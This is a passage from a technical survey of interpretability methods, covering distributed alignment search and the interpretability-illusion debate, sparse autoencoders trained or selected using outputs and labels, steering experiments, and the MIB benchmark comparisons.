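where $\circ$ multiplies entry by entry, $b$ is a learned boundary and $\beta$ controls how sharp it is. With $b = 2.5$ and $\beta = 1$, the second coordinate comes 62% from the source and the third 38%. With $\beta = 0.1$, the figures are 99% and 1%. Training lowers $\beta$ gradually, so gradient descent can move the boundary smoothly at first and later settle on a whole number of coordinates.

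Wu and colleagues applied the method to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters. They told it to say yes only if a price lay between two limits, which it did correctly 85% of the time. They tested four algorithms, all of which would solve the task perfectly:

| Variables in the hypothesised algorithm | Best IIA | Random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the price is above the lower limit | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
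| Whether it is above the lower limit, and whether it is below the upper one | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
| The midpoint of the two limits | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
| The two limits together, as one interval | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

The first two hypotheses clearly fit better. In successful runs, each variable needed only 5 to 10% of the layer's dimensions. The best evidence is that a rotation trained with limits of \$5.49 and \$8.49 also scored 0.95 with limits of \$2.51 and \$5.51. Adding irrelevant text before the instruction, or asking for "True" and "False" instead of "yes" and "no", lowered the best score only slightly.

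The transfer tests matter because the rotation has 16.8 million entries, enough to fit many accidental patterns. On a version of the model with random weights, Boundless DAS reached an IIA of up to 0.69, slightly more than the 0.66 from always giving the most common answer. It even found a subspace that made the random model output "dog" and "give". All of these results fell to zero on the transfer tests.

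Scores around 0.7 are hard to interpret, since even the two poor hypotheses beat a random rotation by about 0.1. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) look for the inputs on which an imperfect hypothesis works. They connect two inputs if swapping activations in both directions gives the outputs the hypothesis predicts, then search for a group in which at least 98% of pairs are connected.

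They tried this on a small GPT-2 model trained to compute $(o_1 \wedge o_2) \vee o_3$, meaning "$o_1$ and $o_2$, or $o_3$". At one position in the middle of the network, DAS found a subspace for the final answer with an IIA of about 0.78. The swaps worked reliably within a group of inputs for which $o_1 \wedge o_2$ was nearly always false. When it is false, the answer equals $o_3$, so swapping a subspace that carries only $o_3$ works as well as swapping one that carries the whole answer. When the researchers added $o_1 \wedge o_2$ to the algorithm as a separate variable, DAS found a nearly perfect subspace for it. The first score was middling because the hypothesized algorithm was too coarse, which the average IIA alone would not have shown.

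### Swaps that open an unused path

A swap can change the output as predicted even though the network doesn't normally use the subspace. To see how, add a fourth activation to the toy layer. It is zero for every input, but the network adds it to the output:

$$y = 2\max(0, a_2) + a_4 .$$

Swapping the third activation has no effect, because the rest of the network never uses it. Swapping the fourth has no effect either, because it is always zero. But swapping along the direction halfway between them does change the output. This direction is $u = (e_3 + e_4)/\sqrt{2}$, where $e_3$ and $e_4$ are the third and fourth axes. If the third activation differs by $\Delta$ between source and base, the two vectors differ by $\Delta/\sqrt{2}$ along $u$. The swap adds this much of $u$ to the base vector, which raises both activations by $\Delta/2$, so the output also changes by $\Delta/2$.

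The swap uses the difference in $a_3$ to set $a_4$ to a value it never takes on ordinary inputs. This result would seem to confirm a hypothesis that the output depends on the labelled concept, which $a_3$ encodes.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, described this problem as an interpretability illusion. It arises when a direction combines a disconnected direction, which varies with the concept but cannot affect the output, with a dormant direction, which could affect the output but doesn't vary. Swapping activations along a combination at angle $\theta$ from one of these two directions changes the output in proportion to $\sin\theta\cos\theta$. This is largest at 45 degrees, so training that rewards changes in the output will favour an equal mixture.

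Transformers have plenty of room for such mixtures in their MLP blocks, which process each token separately. In GPT-2 Small, each block's output matrix maps 3,072 neuron activations to 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the neurons' activation space are disconnected.

Makelov and colleagues looked for the illusion in sentences that mention Mary and John, then say that John gave something to someone. GPT-2 Small correctly continues with "Mary". Earlier research had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 pass on whether the repeated name came first or second, and that later heads use this to choose the other name. The MLP block in layer 8 seemed to contribute little. The researchers trained one DAS direction in that block and another in the residual stream just after it, then swapped activations between sentences with the names in opposite orders:

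| What they swapped | Drop in preference for the correct name | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| All neurons in the MLP block | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

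A drop of more than 100% means that the model came to prefer the wrong name on average. The direction in the MLP block behaves like the toy example. Swapping the whole block doesn't weaken the model's preference, but swapping one direction inside it removes almost half of the preference. Most of this effect disappears when the disconnected part is removed. The direction in the residual stream passes the same test, so DAS can find a subspace that the model uses.

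### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom developed DAS, answer this criticism in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They object to the word "illusion" and to the test. They argue that a layer's activations generally vary along some directions that later layers ignore, so a good direction can have a disconnected part.

Wu and colleagues use a toy network from the original paper, which turns an input $x$ into three activations $(x, 0, x)$ and outputs $2h_2 + h_3 = x$. The third activation carries $x$ to the output, and swapping it between a base with $x = 1$ and a source with $x = 5$ changes the output from 1 to 5. The disconnected part of the third activation's direction is $(0, -0.4, 0.8)$, and the rest is $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. Wu and colleagues calculate that swapping along the rest gives an output of only 1.8, so the test would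 reject the correct direction.

That calculation seems to be mistaken. The vector $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$ is shorter than length 1, so using it directly swaps only part of the difference along its direction. Makelov and colleagues define the test in terms of the subspace that the vector spans. If we rescale the vector to length 1, the output is 5 and the correct direction passes, but so does $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, which they call illusory. A linear network with one output has only one connected direction, and swapping along it always copies the whole output. So the test doesn't distinguish the correct direction from the illusory one here.

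Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is artificial in this toy network, because rotating the hidden layer swaps the roles of the two directions. They add that a similar rotation in GPT-2 would have to mix activations from different components, such as an MLP block and the residual stream.

Wu and colleagues also object to the experiments. They regard flipping 4.2% of answers as a failure to find anything, since GPT-2 solves more than 90% of these sentences and DAS usually scores far higher when it succeeds. They also point out that the preference measure can mislead. If an intervention lowers the probability of the correct name from 0.505 to 0.5025, the preference falls by about 50%, although the probability has barely changed. This is true, but GPT-2 normally prefers the correct name by about 33 to 1. Removing 46.7% of that preference, measured in log-odds, reduces it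 to roughly 6 to 1, a large effect for one direction.

A second experiment in the original paper trained a direction on a single pair of facts, such as the locations of two landmarks. Wu and colleagues rightly object that such a direction may just make the model return the source's answer. DAS needs many training pairs and different pairs for testing.

The two sides agree on most of the measurements. Wu and colleagues repeated the search and found an IIA of about 70% in the residual stream after layer 8, compared with 4% in the MLP block. They traced the information to that layer's attention, whose output had an IIA of about 48%, although no single head had an IIA above zero.

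The remaining disagreement is partly about which question to ask. The direction in the MLP block gives some control over GPT-2's output, and in that sense it is a fact about the network. But a path that is inactive on all ordinary inputs can't help explain how the network produces its answers on them. Makelov and colleagues have the better argument on this point. A high IIA in a wide MLP layer should be treated as weak evidence that the network uses the direction, unless swapping the whole layer has a similar effect or the direction still has its effect after its disconnected part is removed.

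### How much the map may do

DAS rotates activations to look for causal variables, but the theory behind it allows any invertible map between activations and variables. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that if any such map is allowed, any network can be aligned with any algorithm, under assumptions they consider reasonable. Perfect alignment would then be no evidence that the network implements the algorithm.

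Roughly, a powerful enough map can carry out the algorithm itself, so the network only has to pass on the answer. The map can recover the input from the activation vector, calculate the algorithm's variables and, after the swap, choose an activation vector that makes the network give the required answer.

Even a linear map can do some of this if it isn't a rotation. In the original three-activation layer, define the coordinates

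$$z_1 = a_1, \qquad z_2 = a_2 - a_3, \qquad z_3 = a_3,$$

and suppose someone hypothesises that the network computes $2\max(0, z_2 + z_3)$. This always gives the correct output, because $a_3$ cancels. If we swap $z_3$ and convert back to activations, $a_2$ changes by the difference in $a_3$ between source and base, and so the output changes exactly as the hypothesis predicts. The IIA is perfect for an algorithm whose second variable is an activation that the network never reads.

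No rotation can achieve this in the three-activation layer, because any swap along perpendicular directions that moves $a_2$ also copies part of the source's own $a_2$, which spoils the match. With the fourth activation added, the illusion can occur even with a rotation, because $a_4$ is zero in both base and source and there is nothing to copy.

Hypotheses can therefore still fail the test when DAS is restricted to rotations, as the midpoint hypothesis did on Alpaca. But this restriction also assumes that networks store their variables in perpendicular linear subspaces. If a network used the sign of $a_3$ for one purpose and its size for another, DAS would miss a real pair of variables, because both lie along the same axis and no rotation can swap one without the other. Sutter and colleagues call the choice of whether to keep the restriction a dilemma because, without linearity, there is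 no principled way to decide how much extra accuracy justifies a more complicated map.

### Random subspaces, leakage and transfer

Researchers using DAS in 2026 have put more effort into ruling out accidental successes. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, gave language models short texts in which, for example, a cup is blue in reality but green in a painting. They looked for a subspace that determines which of the two colours the model reports. In a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, the swaps succeeded at these rates on new examples:

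| Subspace | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Random, 1 dimension | 0.583 |
| Difference of means, 1 dimension | 0.583 |
| DAS, 1 dimension | 0.883 |
| DAS, 2 dimensions | 0.967 |
| DAS, 4 dimensions | 1.000 |

Swapping along a random direction succeeds more than half the time, because a full-strength swap along almost any direction carries over some information about the source's colour. Steele and colleagues call this leakage and count only how far a method's success rate exceeds that of a random direction. Without this baseline, the difference of means would look like a partial success.

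A random subspace is still a lenient comparison, since nobody has optimised it. Transfer is harder to achieve by accident. The researchers trained a subspace on one kind of context, such as a hypothetical, and used it unchanged on others, such as a character's beliefs or the past. They scored the result as

$$\frac{\text{success on other contexts} - \text{success of a random subspace}}{\text{success on the training context} - \text{success of a random subspace}} .$$

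The three models tested scored 0.73, 0.89 and 0.71, and the researchers had decided in advance that 0.7 would count as a shared mechanism. Two of them only just passed, but the same subspace clearly accounts for much of the models' behavior in different contexts.

Another of their tests checks whether a subspace affects only what it should. They added a rule that blue or green objects go to Anna and red or brown ones to Ben. A subspace trained to change the reported colour always succeeded and never changed the recipient. One trained to change the recipient also always succeeded, but it changed the reported colour in 32% of cases. The researchers take this as evidence that the subspaces are more than accidental fits. The result also limits what either subspace can be said to represent, because swapping a single colour variable that determined both answers would change both. A subspace that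 DAS finds using one output may therefore be the wrong one for another output, even when both depend on the same fact.

Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, used a similar check on three ways a model might choose a pronoun for, say, a technician. It could reuse the pronoun the text gave the technician, repeat the most recent pronoun, or follow a stereotype about the job. Boundless DAS found a subspace for each of these in all six models. The researchers then froze each rotation and tested it on examples designed for the other two. The rotations for the technician's own pronoun and for the stereotype scored high and low on the same examples, so their subspaces probably overlap, even though the search for each one succeeded. The rotation for the most recent pronoun behaved differently, although in some models it also did well on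 examples meant to isolate the technician's own pronoun.

### Comparison with plain activation patching

Plain activation patching swaps the whole output of a component, such as an attention head. It can't overfit because it has nothing to train, but it also can't find a subspace within the component. Kumon and Yanaka (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, compared this method with one-dimensional DAS on sentences like "The man knows who the teacher liked", where "who" means no object should follow "liked". They trained DAS on 200 examples of each construction.

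DAS worked on new sentences with familiar words, but its scores dropped on sentences with a different template and entirely new words, while activation patching's scores hardly changed. Even on familiar words, DAS understated the contribution of attention in the early and middle layers, which would have led the researchers to a different account of where in the model the computation happens. When they trained DAS on individual attention heads, its results were closer to those of patching.

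Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, had more success with one-dimensional DAS. They trained directions for grammatical features such as singular and plural in one language and tested them in others, using 15 languages and four models. The directions had a significantly larger effect on the same construction in other languages than on two controls, unrelated constructions and sentences with random words in place of the correct continuations. The effect was also generally larger than on these controls when the correct continuations used new words. Overfitting is a risk with small, uniform training sets, but DAS can find directions that work on examples quite different from its training examples.

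### Carried digits

The carried digit seems well suited to DAS, because the algorithm is well known and the correct result of every swap can be calculated. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, looked for it in two versions of the 7-billion-parameter language model Olmo 3, one from the stage of training on example answers and the other from the end of reinforcement learning. Probes could read the carried digit from the last token of the prompt with an average accuracy of 71 to 74%, compared with 57% for always guessing the more common value, but steering along the probe's direction had no measurable effect on the answer.

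Dalton then trained Boundless DAS on 1,024 pairs of four-digit sums. In each pair, the carried digit entering one column differed, and swapping it should have changed exactly one digit of the answer. Dalton tried four layers and two positions in the model's written reasoning, and chose the best combination on separate pairs. The results on 64 new pairs were poor:

| | After training on example answers | After reinforcement learning |
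|---|---|---|
| Dimensions in the learned region, out of 4,096 | 2,137 (52%) | 2,102 (51%) |
| Swaps that gave the predicted answer | 1.6% | 12.5% |
| Swaps that left all other digits unchanged | 62.5% | 90.3% |

The success rates correspond to one pair and eight pairs out of 64. Because the whole answer has to be right, guessing is much less likely to succeed than on a yes-or-no task, so 12.5% may not be pure chance. But it is far too low to show that the region contains the carried digit. The size of the regions also suggests that the search failed. On Alpaca, successful subspaces shrank to 5 to 10% of the layer, while these regions occupy half of the layer and still don't transfer the digit.

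The model may spread the digit over several tokens or layers, store it nonlinearly, or add numbers in a way that involves no such variable. Dalton's experiments can't distinguish these explanations from searching in the wrong place or a failure in training. The rotation may also have overfit, since it has 16.8 million entries and there were only 1,024 pairs, but overfitting is unlikely to be the whole explanation because plain activation patching failed too. Dalton screened 31 layer boundaries and, at the best one, replaced all the activations of the eight tokens before the relevant column. This never produced the predicted answer on 64 new pairs.

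## Sparse dictionaries trained or selected with outputs and labels

Distributed alignment search learns a new subspace for every variable, whereas researchers can reuse the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) across variables. But a standard SAE learns from activations alone. Since 2024, several groups have added information about outputs or labels. Some use it to train the dictionary, and others use it to choose entries from an already trained dictionary.

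If a dictionary for the three-activation layer had only one entry, ordinary training would favour $a_1$, training to preserve the output would favour $a_2$, and tying the entry to the labelled concept would favour $a_3$. Real dictionaries have tens of thousands of entries, so they can include many directions, but there may still be far more features than entries.

### Training on the model's output

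Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, replace the activations $a$ with the SAE's reconstruction $\hat a$ and run the rest of the model, whose weights stay fixed. They compare the resulting next-token probabilities $\hat y$ with the original ones $y$, and train the SAE to minimise

$$\mathrm{KL}(\hat y, y) + \lambda \sum_i f_i .$$

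The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are and is zero only when they are identical. The training loss includes the usual sparsity penalty but no reconstruction error, so the dictionary does not have to represent anything that leaves the predictions unchanged.

In a middle layer of GPT-2 Small, three SAEs with similar effects on the model's predictions compared as follows:

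| | Standard | End-to-end | End-to-end with downstream terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active entries per token | 69.4 | 27.5 | 36.8 |
| Entries in use over the whole data set | 26,000 | 22,000 | 15,000 |
| Increase in the model's loss (originally 3.139) | 0.145 | 0.144 | 0.125 |

The end-to-end SAE needed 60% fewer active entries than the standard one, with similar reductions in an early and a late layer. It took 2 to 3.5 times as long to train. Giving the standard SAE a larger dictionary or twice as much data didn't noticeably narrow the gap.

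### The same output by another route

A dictionary can preserve the output and still misdescribe how the model computes it. For example, suppose the earlier toy layer has a fourth activation that is always zero on ordinary inputs, and $y = 2\max(0, a_2) + a_4$. The natural dictionary entry points along the second axis and has strength $\max(0, a_2)$. But an entry along $(0, 2, 0, 1)/\sqrt{5}$ with strength $0.89\max(0, a_2)$ produces the same output with an 11% lower sparsity penalty, so its end-to-end loss is lower, however much data there is. With this entry, a fifth of the output passes through $a_4$, which the network never uses on ordinary inputs.

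Braun and colleagues anticipated the problem and found signs of it. The end-to-end SAE moved activations in later layers much further from their original values than the standard SAE did. Two end-to-end SAEs trained from different random seeds also learned quite different directions, while two standard SAEs learned similar ones.

Their remedy, the third column of the table, adds a penalty for changing the activations $a^{(k)}$ of later layers:

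$$\frac{\beta}{L - l}\sum_{k=l+1}^{L-1} \big\|\hat a^{(k)} - a^{(k)}\big\|^2 ,$$

where $l$ is the SAE's layer and $L$ is the number of layers. In the toy example, this would penalise the detour if the next layer stored $\max(0, a_2)$ and $a_4$ separately. In GPT-2, it brought the later activations about as close to the originals as a standard SAE does, and the learned directions became consistent across seeds. That seems well worth nine extra active entries per token.

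An SAE can have low average loss and still discard particular facts. Chaudhary and Geiger (2024), in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, asked the model which country and continent various cities are in. Replacing layer 1 activations with reconstructions from an SAE trained with the downstream terms removed almost all of this knowledge, whereas a TopK SAE trained on activations alone preserved 95% of it. In layer 5, the SAE with the downstream terms preserved about 80%. Chaudhary and Geiger found no evidence that end-to-end training made countries easier to separate from continents.

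Later work has made the idea work with less compute. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) trains an SAE in the ordinary way, then briefly fine-tunes it on both reconstruction error and KL divergence. The gains slightly exceeded those of full end-to-end training. The reconstruction term should also discourage detours, since writing to $a_4$ in the toy example would now add to the reconstruction error. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) instead adapts the model to the dictionary, so the dictionary then describes a slightly different model.

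### Using gradients to choose the active entries

Gradient SAEs keep reconstruction error as the training loss but change which entries can take part in the reconstruction. Instead of keeping the $k$ entries with the largest strengths $z_i$, as a TopK SAE does, Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Features that Make a Difference*, keep those with the largest

$$z_i\,\big(1 + \beta\,|w_i^\top \nabla \ell|\big),$$

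where $w_i$ is the entry's direction and $\nabla \ell$ is the gradient of the model's next-token loss with respect to the activations. The product $z_i |w_i^\top \nabla \ell|$ estimates how much the loss would change if entry $i$ were switched off. The rule affects only the selection, and each chosen entry keeps its strength $z_i$.

In the three-activation layer, a dictionary with one entry per axis represents the input $(3, 1, 2)$ with strengths of 3, 1 and 2. If the output $y$ replaces the loss, the gradient is $(0, 2, 0)$. With $k = 1$, TopK keeps the first entry because it is the strongest. The gradient rule scores the entries 3, $1 + 2\beta$ and 2, so it keeps the second when $\beta > 1$. Unselected entries get no update on that input, so over time the dictionary learns to reconstruct activations from directions that influence the loss.

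Olmo and colleagues set $\beta$ to 100,000. The slopes along their dictionary directions averaged only 0.00002 to 0.00003, so the gradient typically multiplies an entry's score by three or four.

On GPT-2 Small, gradient SAEs reconstructed activations about as accurately as TopK SAEs, and their reconstructions harmed the model's predictions slightly less at the same sparsity. This advantage in predictions also held on larger versions of GPT-2. With 32 active entries, 34% of the gradient SAE's dictionary was dead (never active over five batches), compared with 43% for TopK and 29% for end-to-end SAEs.

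The results were more striking in steering experiments, where the researchers added one dictionary direction at a time to the activations and measured the probability of the tokens that the direction points to most strongly. With gradient SAEs, this probability increased on average more than five times as much as with TopK SAEs, while other tokens gained less. The strongest entries of both kinds had about equally large effects, and the difference came from fewer gradient SAE entries having no effect. This makes it less likely that the method found artificial directions with unusually large effects. Three human raters judged the two kinds of entries similarly interpretable.

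These tests cover single tokens, so it isn't clear whether the entries would also be better for steering a topic or an opinion. The gradient can also be near zero where a larger change to the activation would affect the loss. Because the loss depends on which token comes next, encoding an activation vector requires the following text as well as a backward pass.

Gradient SAEs should be less prone to detours than purely end-to-end SAEs because they still have to reconstruct real activations. Olmo and colleagues cite a hypothesis by Daniel Lee and Stefan Heimersheim that end-to-end SAEs use regions that activations don't normally occupy, which would explain why their entries have weaker effects. A later paper, *Beyond Input Activations* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), also uses gradients to identify influential entries.

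### Assigning entries to labelled concepts

Labels can determine the dictionary's structure before training. *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations* (El Harzli, Wallner and colleagues, 2026) gives each concept its own block of entries. The block is zero when an input lacks the concept and otherwise takes learned values that are the same for every input with the concept. A linear decoder, learned at the same time as these values, turns the blocks into a reconstruction. The method has no encoder or sparsity penalty because the labels determine which entries are zero.

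This turns out to be a familiar method. A block whose values never vary always contributes the same vector $v_k$ to the reconstruction, so for input $n$

$$\hat a_n = \sum_k s_{nk}\, v_k ,$$

where $s_{nk}$ is 1 if the input contains concept $k$ and 0 otherwise. That is a linear regression of the activations on the labels, much like the patterns that Pahde and colleagues use as concept directions. El Harzli and colleagues suggest larger blocks as a way to get finer edits, but in this version a larger block can't improve the fit. They also describe a version with an encoder, which would let a concept's strength vary between inputs, but they haven't trained it.

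El Harzli and colleagues tested the method on the prompt embeddings of the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5, using about 1,500 prompts. Replacing the "brown hair" block with the "blond hair" block changed the hair colour correctly in all of the more than 50 images they inspected, including images with feature combinations missing from the training prompts. Other parts of the picture sometimes changed too. The test is easy because each prompt states its concepts in words. The researchers also didn't compare their edits with those of other methods.

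A dictionary built this way contains only the concepts that somebody listed, so it lacks the main advantage of an SAE, which can find concepts that nobody listed. Some related methods keep more of this advantage. For example, CASL combines an unsupervised SAE with labelled concepts.

### Selecting entries by swapping them

Selection is cheaper than retraining, and it works with the dictionaries that research groups have already released. Desiderata-based masking applies the swapping test from distributed alignment search to a fixed dictionary. It gives each entry a mask value $m_i$ between 0 and 1 and replaces the base activations with

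$$a_{\text{new}} = a_{\text{base}} + \sum_i m_i\,\big(f_i^{\text{source}} - f_i^{\text{base}}\big)\, w_i .$$

Gradient descent adjusts the mask until the network's output after the swap matches the hypothesised algorithm's. As in Boundless DAS, the mask sharpens during training until every $m_i$ is close to 0 or 1, so the result is a list of selected entries. This version, from the interpretability benchmark *MIB* (2025), keeps the part of the base activations that the SAE fails to reconstruct, so that the reconstruction error doesn't affect the network's answer.

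The "desiderata" specify what a swap should change and what it should leave alone. Chaudhary and Geiger looked for entries that carry a city's country but not its continent. Copying such entries from a prompt about Tokyo into one about Paris should make the model place Paris in Japan but still in Europe. Without the requirement that the continent stay the same, the mask could select everything about the city.

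A mask has one number per dictionary entry, so it is much less prone to overfitting than the full rotation in Boundless DAS. The dictionary doesn't have to be an SAE. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) computes directions from 500 activation vectors by singular value decomposition, which is closely related to PCA, then trains the mask on 80 examples, with a penalty that keeps the selected subspace small. On *MIB*'s tasks, masked SAE entries have generally done no better than masked neurons.

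### Selecting entries with labels

For steering, researchers often select entries that respond differently to two classes of text. He, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *SAE-SSV*, do this in three steps:

1. Rank each entry by the variance of its strength between the classes divided by its variance within them, and keep the top 128 out of 16,000 or 32,000.
2. Train 50 linear classifiers on random subsets of the labelled examples, average their weights, and keep the smallest set of entries that best separates the classes.
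3. Learn a vector $v$ to add to the strengths of those entries, starting from the difference of class means.

Write $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ for the mean entry strengths of the target class and the opposite class. The third step minimises

$$\|f + v - \mu_+\|^2 - \|f + v - \mu_-\|^2 + \ell_{\text{text}} + \beta \sum_i |v_i| ,$$

where $\ell_{\text{text}}$ is a language-modelling loss that penalises degraded text. The squares of $v$ cancel in the first two terms, which leaves $-2v^\top(\mu_+ - \mu_-)$ plus a constant. The labels therefore always push $v$ in the direction of the difference of class means, however long it already is. Any useful departure from that direction has to come from the other two terms, and mainly from the model's response.

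The ablations on Llama 3.1 8B fit this reading. The goal was to make negative text positive, and a language model judged the results:

| Version | Success | Incoherent or irrelevant text |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 12.3% | 8.5% |
| Selected entries, untrained vector | 13.7% | 12.4% |
| Trained without the text loss | 28.6% | 43.3% |
| Full method | 63.2% | 13.3% |

Selecting entries with labels had almost no effect until the researchers also trained the vector. The full method transferred only partly to new data. On film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes, the success rate rose from 20% to 38%, but the share of unusable text also rose, from 17% to 29%.

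Some of the selected entries are hard to connect with the concept. The one with the largest weight on the sentiment task responds to negative remarks about film characters, but the top ten also include entries for punctuation and legal injunctions. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) studies such rankings more widely and finds that taking the entries with the highest statistical scores is suboptimal for steering. An SAE may split one concept over several entries, and those pointing in nearly the same direction as a probe tend to steer about equally well, so the paper suggests adding these neighbours to the selection.

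### Selecting entries by their effect on the output

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, separate what activates an entry from what the entry does. They first multiply its direction by the model's output matrix, which gives the 20 tokens it should promote most. The input score is the share of the entry's top activating tokens that are on this list. For the output score, they strongly increase the entry's strength on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and compute

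$$\Big(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\Big)\,p$$

for the highest-ranked token on the list, where $p$ is its probability, $r$ its rank and $|V|$ the size of the vocabulary. The score is the increase in this quantity. A token with a probability of 1% can rank no lower than 100th, so in a vocabulary of hundreds of thousands of tokens the first factor is close to 1 and the score is practically the token's probability.

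In two Gemma 2 models, entries in early layers tended to have high input scores, entries in late layers tended to have high output scores, and few entries had both. One early entry fired on the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82 but an output score near zero. Turning it up had no useful effect, and turning it up further made the model repeat "school". A late entry for "hair" had an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81, and steering with it made the model write fluent sentences about hair. Someone choosing entries by reading the texts that activate them could easily have picked the "primary" entry and rejected the "hair" entry.

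Removing entries with output scores below 0.01 discarded about 60% of them. This raised the average number of target tokens per generated text by about 0.4, from between 0.5 and 0.6. Removing the same number of entries at random didn't help. The test is somewhat circular, because the same 20 tokens are used to compute the score and to measure success.

AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, provides a more independent test because a language model judges the text. Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement over the benchmark's published SAE results, but their own run without any filter also scored well above those results. Keeping only entries with output scores of at least 0.1 raised that run's score from 0.293 to 0.546 in one layer (1.9 times) and from 0.387 to 0.470 in another (1.2 times). Part of this gain may come from skipping concepts that the dictionary handles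 badly, since the benchmark pairs each concept with one entry and discarding an entry discards its concept.

Researchers can also select entries by labels first and then by output effects. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) keeps the 300 entries that fire more often on task prompts than on neutral ones, then drops those that barely change the output distribution when fixed at a set strength. Some of the remaining entries were still hard to use. In a 9-billion-parameter model, 2.7% of the entries in layer 20 and 46% in layer 36 didn't respond adequately even at the strongest setting.

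### Directions that the dictionary lacks

Selecting entries can't add a direction to the dictionary, however good the labels are. The masking formula changes the activations only along the directions $w_i$ of the selected entries. If a dictionary for the three-activation layer contains only the first and third axes, no mask can change the output.

A missing direction is harder to notice when a related one is present. Suppose an SAE has merged "ball" and "court" into one entry. A researcher with perfect labels for balls would probably select this entry, and it might detect balls quite well. But swapping it would copy the court along with the ball. Retraining on the output might not separate them either, if both raise the score for "basketball" and seldom occur apart.

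A large dictionary usually spans the whole activation space, so a weighted sum of its entries can reproduce almost any direction. A method that fits the weights freely, as *SAE-SSV* does for the few entries it selects, could therefore construct a direction missing from the dictionary if it used enough entries. But that direction would be much like one fitted to the raw activations, and the descriptions of the individual entries would no longer explain it.

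Choosing the best of thousands of dictionary entries also makes success by chance more likely. Shi and colleagues describe experiments in which SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. A dictionary of random directions is therefore a useful control for any selection method.

If selecting dictionary entries fails, searching the raw activations can help explain why. Chaudhary and Geiger ran distributed alignment search on the same layers of GPT-2 and found subspaces that separated a city's country from its continent. The layers therefore encoded this information linearly, so the failure came from either the dictionaries or the way entries were selected from them.

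## Comparisons on locating a variable the model uses

Chaudhary and Geiger compared distributed alignment search (DAS) with selected SAE entries on only one small model and one kind of fact. In 2025, *MIB* (Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark) made the comparison more broadly. It tests every method on the same input pairs and hypothesised algorithms, using the same metric, so its results are easier to compare than numbers from separate papers.

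### Tasks and pairs

For each task, the benchmark specifies an algorithm with a named variable, and a method has to find the part of a layer that carries it. There are five tasks:

- Facts about cities. This task comes from an earlier benchmark called RAVEL, and the variables are a city's country, continent and language.
- Multiple-choice questions with the answer in the prompt, such as the colour of a box that the prompt has just called brown. The variables are the position of the right option and the letter printed next to it.
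- School science questions in the same format.
- Sums of two-digit numbers, where the variable is the carried digit.
- The sentences about Mary and John from the dispute over DAS.

The models are Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B, Qwen 2.5 0.5B and GPT-2 Small, though not every model is tested on every task. The score is interchange intervention accuracy, except on the sentences about Mary and John, where it is the error in predicting the model's preference between the two names. The researchers leave out any pair in which the model gets either of the original inputs wrong.

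The meaning of a score depends heavily on the question pairs used. Suppose the base question lists the right answer, pink, fourth among options labelled A, B, C and D, and the source question lists it third among options labelled E, Z, F and L. If a swap transfers only the position of the right option, the model should answer C, the third label in the base question. If it transfers the answer letter itself, the model should answer F. Other pairs change only the position or only the labels, and a variable's score averages over all three kinds of pair. For the position variable, a swap with no effect scores about a third, because the model's original answer matches the predicted one only when the labels alone change. A swap that copies the finished answer also scores about a third, because that answer matches the prediction only when the position alone changes.

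For the cities, a base prompt might ask which continent Paris is on. The source is either a question about a different attribute or a Wikipedia sentence that mentions another city. As in Chaudhary and Geiger's test, a swap should change one attribute and leave the others unchanged. Half of the base prompts ask about the swapped attribute and half ask about another, so a method can't do well by copying everything about the other city. This split also means that a swap with no effect scores at least 50%, and more for continents, because two cities are often on the same continent.

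### Learned directions and selected directions

Besides DAS, the benchmark tests methods that apply desiderata-based masking to a fixed list of directions. The list can be the layer's individual activations (which *MIB* calls neurons, though most of them belong to the residual stream), its principal components, or the entries of a ready-made SAE. As a baseline, the researchers also swapped the whole activation vector. These are the scores for Gemma 2 in the best layer:

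| Method | Continent | Country | Position of the right option | Carried digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 85 | 67 | 93 | 35 |
| Masked neurons | 71 | 65 | 84 | 43 |
| Masked PCA components | 70 | 53 | 81 | 44 |
| Masked SAE entries | 72 | 56 | 65 | 44 |
| Whole vector | 62 | 57 | 77 | 35 |

Every row except the last uses supervision, so this is not a comparison of supervised DAS with unsupervised PCA and SAEs. PCA and the SAE found their directions without labels, but a mask trained on the hypothesised algorithm's outputs then chose among them. The masks and DAS are both trained to make swaps give the predicted answer, which is what the benchmark scores on other examples. So it isn't surprising that DAS usually comes first, and *MIB* treats it as a ceiling for the other methods. The comparison is still useful because it shows how much worse a method does when it can only choose from directions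 it was given.

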